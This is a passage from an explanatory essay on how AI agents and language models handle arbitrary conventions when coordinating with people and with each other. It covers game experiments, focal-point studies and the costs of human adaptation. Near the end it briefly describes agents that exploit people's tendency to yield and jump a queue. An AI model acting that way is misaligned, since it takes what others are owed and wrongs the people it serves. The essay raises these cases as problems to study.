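More reasoning did not help two of the smaller models recognize that an arbitrary code was arbitrary. Playing Cat and Dog with copies of itself, GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast scored between −0.75 and 1.20 and did not improve at higher effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made these models more likely to invent a convention and assume that their partner would follow it.

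Three newer models responded differently. The table shows how often each removed the wall when playing Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 improved sharply at higher effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. General capability therefore poorly predicts how a model will handle a missing convention, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

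### Written principles of coordination

Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short set of written principles that developers would agree on and put in every agent's prompt. Their own version instructs the model to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To do this, the model checks whether a different but equivalent code could replace the one it plans to use, and whether the players could swap the roles it has assigned.

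The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination to play Cat and Dog. With these principles, every pair earned a perfect 5 points in every game. Without them, pairs of different models averaged 2.9. With worked examples of good coordination from three other games, those pairs averaged 4.8, but some combinations still failed badly. Each combination played only five games, so the value of the examples is uncertain.

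The principles lowered scores in games where a convention would have been useful. In the ten-round game of ad-hoc conventions, partners can try a signal, see what it leads to and then keep using it. GPT-5.2, playing with copies of itself, averaged 82.7 without the principles but only 50 with them, because it gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. Hayler and colleagues prefer this caution to the opposite fault, since an agent that plays safe avoids disastrous mismatches. When programs from different models played together, the principles also cut the average in Tiny Hanabi Fixed from 9.5 to 7.1, probably because they discouraged the alphabetical code that the models already shared.

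The same thing could happen with people. Driving on the right is arbitrary by the test in these principles, since driving on the left would work equally well. An agent that took the test literally would give up conventions its human partners rely on. The principles ask the model to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential, which requires knowing what people in that place do. Removing the wall should work with a human Bob, since anyone can recognise a cat. But every partner in these experiments was a language model, so the experiments don't show how people would interpret the light.

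The researchers also had a language model rewrite the principles over 20 rounds, keeping versions that improved scores in Cat and Dog and on the bridge. The selected version is about a third as long as the handwritten one. It favours actions that would make sense under several readings and warns against those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved on the handwritten version when Grok 4.1 Fast played with copies of itself.

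### Conventions in groups of language models

Models that interact repeatedly can form a convention without written principles. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports experiments on groups of 24 agents, each group built from a single model. In every interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a wider group.

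Every group settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

In the matching game, chance decides between equally good options, but here some letters won much more often than others. Some models favoured certain letters from the start, which explains part of the difference, but a bias also emerged among agents that individually had none. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first interaction, too close to half to count as a preference. It then almost always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, whichever letter it had chosen. By the third interaction, it was treating the letters differently. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M 85 per cent of the time, while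 those that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Overall, agents now chose M 56 per cent of the time, and each further match on M strengthened this bias, which a test of one agent's first choice would not have detected.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent) in a group of 48 Llama-3 agents that had settled on their weaker letter to 67 per cent with Llama-2. Llama-3.1 groups gave up the weaker letter without any such agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

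A person who joined a group of models could therefore find its convention very easy or almost impossible to change, depending on the model and the convention. But the experiment included no people and no groups that combined different models. It also used letters with little meaning, whereas people would have their own preferences about most real choices.

### The focal points of models and people

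It is easier to test whether models share human focal points, because people's answers in earlier experiments can serve as a benchmark. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered for a study published in 2010. They measured agreement by multiplying the chance that two respondents choose the same option by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores 1 and complete agreement scores 5.

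When the task was to match a partner, people averaged 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50 among themselves, and Qwen models 1.92 and 2.14. A mixed set of seven models was competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Models that agree with one another can still disagree with people. In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida by a large margin, while the models tended to choose the first option listed. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to look for the odd one out, they almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Their score rose to 2.86, nearly the same as the 2.88 for people, but a model that chose Ontario would not have matched the people who chose Florida.

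People and models also differed on other questions. People overwhelmingly chose to win money rather than champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, but the models' most common choice was chocolate. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime.

Aharon and colleagues also pooled human answers with those of one model, GPT-oss-120B. Agreement on the matching task was lower in the pool than among people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. These drops understate how poorly people and the model matched each other, because the pool also includes pairs of human answers and pairs of model answers. If the pool was half human, only about half the pairs were mixed. Even if the model agreed with itself no better than chance, the mixed pairs in Nottingham could have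 scored at most about 1.03, which is barely better than chance.

The wording of the task may explain part of this. The standard prompt described the model's partner as another language model. When a different prompt described the model as coming from the city in question and its partner as a person from there, the drop shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. In a question about times of the week, models given this prompt nearly always chose Saturday night, as people had.

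Local knowledge could also lead a model to the wrong answer. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often answered the question about years with 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. This answer drew on a fact about Nottingham, but not the one most people there would use. The human answers also come from particular groups at one time, and focal points can change within a generation, as Schelling's did.

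Models matched people better in a game about position. Two players each assign discs on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When GPT-oss was paired with recorded human choices, the pair earned 60.8 points, compared with 51.5 for two people. The model seems to have treated closeness as people do, but a simple rule that needs no language and gives each disc to the nearest player earned more in its place, with 65.6 points for the pair.

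### Hints that people would understand

Language models may make inferences as people do, even where they don't favour the same places or numbers. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game called Hint-Guess. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of her own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds a red 1 and a blue 2, and the hinter can show a red 3 or a green 4. The green 4 resembles neither card, but it suggests the blue 2, because a hinter who meant the red 1 would have shown the red 3.

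In three kinds of game, including one that required this sort of inference, models that chose their own moves always gave the hint a person would give. In a harder kind that combined this inference with similarity between cards, they did so 94 per cent of the time. When the models played with one another, they did about as well as people had in an earlier study. Programs written by the models did poorly because they fell back on alphabetical order or the position of a card. A developer who wants human-like hints therefore has reason to let the model choose its moves during play, even though a program is cheaper to run.

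Success in Hint-Guess does not carry over to Hanabi. In a reduced version with three colours, three ranks and a top score of 9, the models fell well short of the 7.7 that a reinforcement-learning method had reached. A common failure involved the "Good Touch Principle", a convention among Hanabi players that a hint should point only to cards the team will play. The model receiving the hint had learned this convention from human text and assumed it applied, but the model giving the hint was not using it, and the receiver had no way to tell.

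Hayler and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on full Hanabi in which the strongest language models averaged about 15 points out of 25 with help from software that worked out what each hint implied. Experienced people score above 20. Fukushima and colleagues had language models play with hand-written agents under slightly altered rules. In one set of games, GPT-5.4 discarded on 755 of its 1,341 turns and played a card on only 158. The closest evidence about human partners comes from DeepSeek-R1's games with the human proxies, which are also models.

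### Shorthand with a regular partner

People who keep working together also make new conventions. Psychologists study this with tangrams, abstract figures that have no agreed names. One person describes a figure and the other picks it out. A long description in the first round, such as "the person kneeling with one arm stretched out", might shrink to "the kneeler" a few rounds later. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs of people used shorter messages as the game went on, and listeners chose faster.

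*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could form conventions with people. Each pair consisted of two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one of each, and played 50 rounds, taking turns describing and choosing. The model received the same instructions as the human participants, who did not know whether their partner was human.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) summarises results in which pairs of people became more accurate and used more consistent wording over the rounds, as did pairs of GPT-5 copies, but mixed pairs performed poorly. It also reports that prompting the model to write shorter, more human-like descriptions did not solve the problem. The model could evidently form a shorthand with copies of itself, and wordiness alone does not explain why it failed to form one with people. This is the clearest live test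 of a language model's conventions with human partners, but it covers only one model, from October 2025, at low reasoning effort.

Training can help models form conventions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models on examples from human conversations, and they became better at forming conventions in games of this kind, which they had not practised. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) used simulated games between models, with no additional human data, to train speakers to communicate successfully in fewer words. When the trained model played games about photographs with human listeners, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and communication became 16 per cent more successful.

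That training was for the speaker's role, so the result shows that people can follow a shorthand a model introduces. It leaves open whether the model could follow one a person introduces, which the tangram game with alternating roles also requires.

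## Why a shared goal does not settle the matter

Most of the agents described so far had the same goal as their partners, because their developers rewarded both players with the same score. Many of them failed anyway. This bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, since it is natural to suppose that a capable agent with the right goal will be a safe teammate. The argument against that supposition has four premises:

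1. The agent wants what the human wants, so it ranks the possible outcomes as she does.
2. The goal leaves at least two joint plans equally good.
3. The human has settled on one of these plans and is carrying out her part of it.
4. If the agent carries out its part of a different plan, the result is bad by the standard they share.

An agent can therefore have the right goal, pursue it skillfully and still fail to achieve it. Changing the goal would not help. In the dinner game, an agent that goes to Fabio's lacks only the knowledge that its partner goes to Luigi's.

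Any of the premises can fail in a particular case. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two people rarely share exactly the same goal, since even teammates who both want to win may care who scores the winning point. Some tasks have one clearly best plan, and sometimes the human has not settled on a plan. Correct goals are not enough in general, but how often they fall short depends on the task.

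An agent that knew what it was missing could ask. Suppose asking loses the agent c points and always gets a true answer, and the agent thinks its partner will go to Luigi's with probability p. Asking scores 1 − c, while guessing scores p or 1 − p on average, whichever is larger, so the agent should ask whenever c is less than both p and 1 − p. If it has no idea where she will go, it should ask whenever doing so loses less than half a point. But an agent trained by self-play has in effect learned that p is 0 or 1, so it would not give up any points to ask. Making it less certain of its goal would not fix this, because its mistake is about what she will do.

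By the same reasoning, high scores with other AI systems do not show that an agent works well with people. Fukushima and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that pair AI agents only with one another.

### How people judge the agents they play with

A team's score also does not measure what the human thinks of her partner, which may decide whether she keeps working with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The players did not know which agent they had, and the researchers varied the order.

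Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. They were divided only on which agent took more mental effort. Three players scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

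Some players found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had stopped trying to work with it. One player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after the agent had ignored several hints.

The same team then ran a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), and analysed results from 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, again without knowing which agent they were playing with. The first game in each set of four was practice. After each set, players rated six statements about teamwork, such as whether they understood the agent's intentions and trusted it to do the right thing. The study used eight agents, including RandomBot, which makes random moves.

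Without RandomBot, the correlation between the rating and the score that people and agents achieved together was only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect relationship. The correlation with an agent's average score alongside unrelated AI agents was 0.05, which is not significant. People gave low ratings to the two agents that did best with unrelated AI partners, at 16.4 and 16.1 points. Off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8 with those partners and were among the highest rated. AI-only scores were still somewhat informative, since an agent's average with agents from other runs of its own training method had a correlation of 0.23 with the rating.

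These figures come from many players but only seven agents, which differ in too many ways to show which property people were responding to. The 2021 study left open whether people can rate a learned agent above rule-based ones, and the result for off-belief agents shows that they can. The 2025 players rated SmartBot and the Other-Play agent about equally. Experience might explain this difference from the 2021 study, whose less experienced players also rated those two agents alike.

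The 2025 study gave players a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", which came close to measuring whom they blamed for a bad result, a question missing from both questionnaires. When players clicked it after an agent played a card, the agent could have known in 43 per cent of cases that the card would not fit. When they clicked it after a discard, the agent could have known in 13 per cent of cases that the card was playable. The remaining clicks must have had other causes. Some may have been for moves that made sense under a convention the player did not share, though the button did not record reasons.

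An agent that uses hints as people do can seem more human. In 2019 Claire Liang and others tested a Hanabi agent that chooses hints by considering both what they state and what a listener would infer from them. Fukushima and colleagues report that the study collected 246 completed surveys and that 41 per cent of this agent's partners thought it was a person, compared with 24 per cent of a baseline agent's partners. According to Siu and colleagues, all the players came from online gaming communities, and this difference was the survey's only significant result. The survey therefore does not show that players trusted the agent more.

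Newer work has tried to improve the questionnaires. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops scales for how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with a rule-based agent, with a learned agent that had trained alongside the rule-based one, and with another person. Neither of Siu and colleagues' studies had people play with another person for comparison.

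### Miscoordination beside conflict and collusion

Researchers who study AI risk treat failures between partners with the same goal as a separate category. *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, a 2021 commentary in *Nature* by Allan Dafoe and five colleagues, was an early statement of the wider problem. Rohin Shah, summarizing it in the Alignment Newsletter, describes it as a call to build AI systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action, instead of autonomous systems designed for settings without other people. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the group thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

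A companion report, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, classifies such problems partly by how much the participants' interests agree or conflict. Hammond and colleagues divide the failures more sharply, by whether the agents share goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | Cooperation | Two cars pull over to opposite sides and block an ambulance |
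| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Cooperation | Users of a shared resource exhaust it |
| Collusion | In competition | Competition | Sellers' pricing programs jointly keep prices high |

The ambulance example comes from an experiment in the report, in which Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American practice of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian practice of moving left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while the original models failed in 2 of 40. The researchers chose conventions that clash, so the experiment shows how much damage a mismatch can do but not how often one would arise. A mismatch can also harm someone outside the partnership, here the patient in the ambulance.

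The category has since appeared in legal writing. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) lists miscoordination and conflict separately among the failures it cites as grounds for intervention.

### Whether this is only a lack of competence

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it concerns alignment. The British driver on her first morning in France lacks local knowledge, as the agent does, but there is nothing wrong with her values. Hammond and colleagues' report is consistent with this view. They leave the alignment of single systems out of scope, and they expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. By contrast, they warn that more capable systems may produce worse outcomes from conflict and collusion.

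The sceptic is right about classification, because the argument assumes that the agent's goals are aligned and so cannot show that they aren't. But a developer who checked only that an agent had the right goal and played superbly with copies of itself would still miss that it coordinates poorly with human partners. Hammond and colleagues say that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. If the argument from conventions is right, alignment is also not enough to prevent miscoordination when their interests are the same.

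Further self-play would not remove the fault either. The agent would have to notice that it does not know its partner's convention. Hammond and colleagues expect general progress to help with this kind of skill, while Dafoe and colleagues doubted that it would develop without deliberate work. Results with language models are mixed so far, and newer models do not always handle an arbitrary signal better than older ones.

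Hammond and colleagues note that when partners share a goal, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it, because nobody gains by lying. But someone first has to realise that there is a choice to announce, which they say may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. The partners also need time to communicate, and two drivers who reach a junction together may have less than a second.

### Waiting for people to adapt

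Miscoordination might be temporary, since people get used to the quirks of machines. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), which Siu and colleagues interpret as people adapting their play. Each player had a different agent in the second set, so this rise cannot come from learning one agent's habits. Scores also rose within each set, which could reflect such learning, but that rise fell just short of significance (p = 0.061).

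People who worked with one agent for months would surely learn more about it than they could in three games, but some habits are hard to detect. Siu and colleagues doubt that people could work out an Other-Play agent's private hint codes without long observation. Dizdarević and colleagues warn that rigid conventions can be a safety risk where people cannot adapt. A pedestrian may meet a particular kind of driverless car only once, and a mistake at that meeting could kill her.

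People's adaptation to an agent can also go out of date. If a developer replaces the agent's policy overnight, people who adjusted to the old one are left with habits that suit neither the new agent nor other people.

### Who should bear the cost

Even where people could adapt to an AI agent's conventions, someone has to decide whether they should have to. Leaving both sides to adjust is a risky default, because two partners who adapt at the same time can keep failing to coordinate.

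Dizdarević and colleagues designed their Hanabi challenge so that only the agent adapts, because human behaviour can change only so far. Another reason to adapt the agent is that teaching people takes longer. A developer can change a policy once and copy it to every agent, but people have to learn one at a time. If a million people each spend an hour learning an agent's habits, they spend about 500 working years in total.

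The burden also falls more heavily on experienced players. Siu and colleagues divided the players in their 2021 study into 10 novices and 19 experts, based on self-rated experience. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly, but the experts rated the Other-Play agent lower than the novices did on all five measures compared, including teamwork and comfort. The suggested explanation is that experts act quickly by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do when a partner's moves fit no pattern they know. If so, the most skilled people would have to unlearn the most. Siu and colleagues point out that these people are also likely to be the first to use AI in working settings.

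Consent also matters, because someone who buys a household robot has agreed to learn something about it, while a pedestrian has made no agreement with the owner of a passing car.

People should still do the adapting in some cases. A train cannot swerve, so people learn to keep clear of it at level crossings. An agent that serves people with many different conventions may also have to choose one and publish it. But making people discover an agent's convention through failed interactions seems hard to justify when its developer could have told them beforehand.

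### When agents change people's habits

A widely used agent can become one of people's most common partners. Suppose people always go to Luigi's and agents always go to Fabio's, and nobody knows in advance which kind of partner she will meet. Once agents make up more than half of her partners, a person is more likely to meet her partner if she goes to Fabio's, even though she will miss the human ones.

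The share can be much smaller when a mismatch is costly, as in Lewis's variant of the meeting problem. Suppose people have settled on the first place, where a meeting earns 3 points instead of 1 but a person who goes alone loses 26, and a share s of everyone's partners are agents that always go to the second. Going to the first place then earns

3(1 − s) − 26s = 3 − 29s

on average, and going to the second earns s. People should abandon the first place as soon as s exceeds 0.1. Each person who leaves makes it riskier for the others to stay, so the whole population could end up meeting for 1 point instead of 3. Self-play, which rarely reaches the first place, would tend to produce just such agents. None of them needs a wrong goal to do this harm.

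People who can recognise an agent beforehand can keep one habit for agents and another for people, which is a reason to mark driverless cars clearly. Otherwise, the shift in people's habits could be hard to undo. Records of human behaviour made after the shift would already reflect the agents' influence, so a developer who based a new agent on those records would reinforce the new habit.

How readily people would change is an open question, since the letter-choosing experiments described earlier involved only language models.

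### Bad conventions and moves that look bad

If agents should normally follow people's conventions, they will follow some poor ones. Suppose everybody in Lewis's variant already goes to the second place. An agent does best to join them as long as they keep going there, even though everyone would earn more if they all went to the first.

An agent can follow a convention today and still propose a better one. The change is worth 2 extra points per meeting, so partners who each lost 10 points by discussing it would recover them in five meetings. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Köster and others in which trained agents learned to switch between conventions, sometimes to the detriment of their own objective. They also cite Hadfield-Menell and others, who found that "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, can help a group adapt by giving its members more information. This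 finding is a reason for caution about rules that seem useless.

Performance can also suffer when a good move looks like a mistake. Siu and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, which observers first took for an error and later recognised as decisive. In a cooperative game, an agent could lose its partner's trust by making such a move. Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid these moves or explaining them to the partner in advance. The second option lets the agent make the better move, provided there is time to explain it.

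Siu and colleagues estimate that the teamwork rating, on a scale from 0 to 35, is 9 points lower for each additional percentage point of discards that throw away a card known to be playable. But except for RandomBot, no agent made such discards more than about half a per cent of the time, so the estimate extends beyond the data. It also covers only moves that are nearly always bad, and people might forgive a strange move that soon turned out well.

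Other conventions are bad because they are unfair, such as a custom that the newest member of a team always gets the worst job. The newcomer may go along with it and still want something else. The members then no longer share a goal, and skill at coordination cannot determine whose interests the agent should serve.

### Queues and rights of way

Lerer and Peysakhovich's examples of what social conventions determine include which side of the road to drive on, who has right of way when walking and what counts as polite. Their method handles all of these the same way, but breaking some conventions wrongs a particular person. A friend who goes to the wrong restaurant by mistake has spoiled the evening, whereas someone who jumps a queue has taken a place that others had a claim to.

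Suppose ten people are waiting at a counter where each customer takes one minute, and a robot arrives to collect a parcel. If it joins the back, it waits ten minutes. If it goes to the front, it does not wait, but each of the ten people waits one minute longer. The total waiting time is the same, so an agent rewarded for keeping the total low would have no reason to prefer the back, although the people in the queue would not see the two options as equal.

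The first premise of the argument fails here. People want to be served in the order they arrived as well as quickly, and the reward omitted the order. This is a misalignment in the ordinary sense, and the developer has to correct the goal.

Teaching the agent to predict people would not be enough, and could make matters worse. An agent that expects people to step aside can exploit this. The self-play cooks that held their course until the human moved show how this might look, although they did not intend to take advantage. In the dinner game, a person who breaks the convention usually loses, so the convention needs little enforcement, whereas a queue-jumper gains unless somebody objects. An agent that respects the queue only when it expects objections will push in front of the people least likely to complain.

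It is arbitrary whether the uphill or the downhill driver goes first on a narrow road, but once a place has adopted a right-of-way rule, the driver with priority is entitled to have the other yield. An agent instructed to avoid relying on arbitrary conventions would therefore need an exception for rules like this one.

People can also give up their priority, and an agent has to recognise when they do. The parents standing at the kerb gave up theirs by waving a driverless car past, but the car stopped for them anyway, which left both sides unsure whose turn it was.
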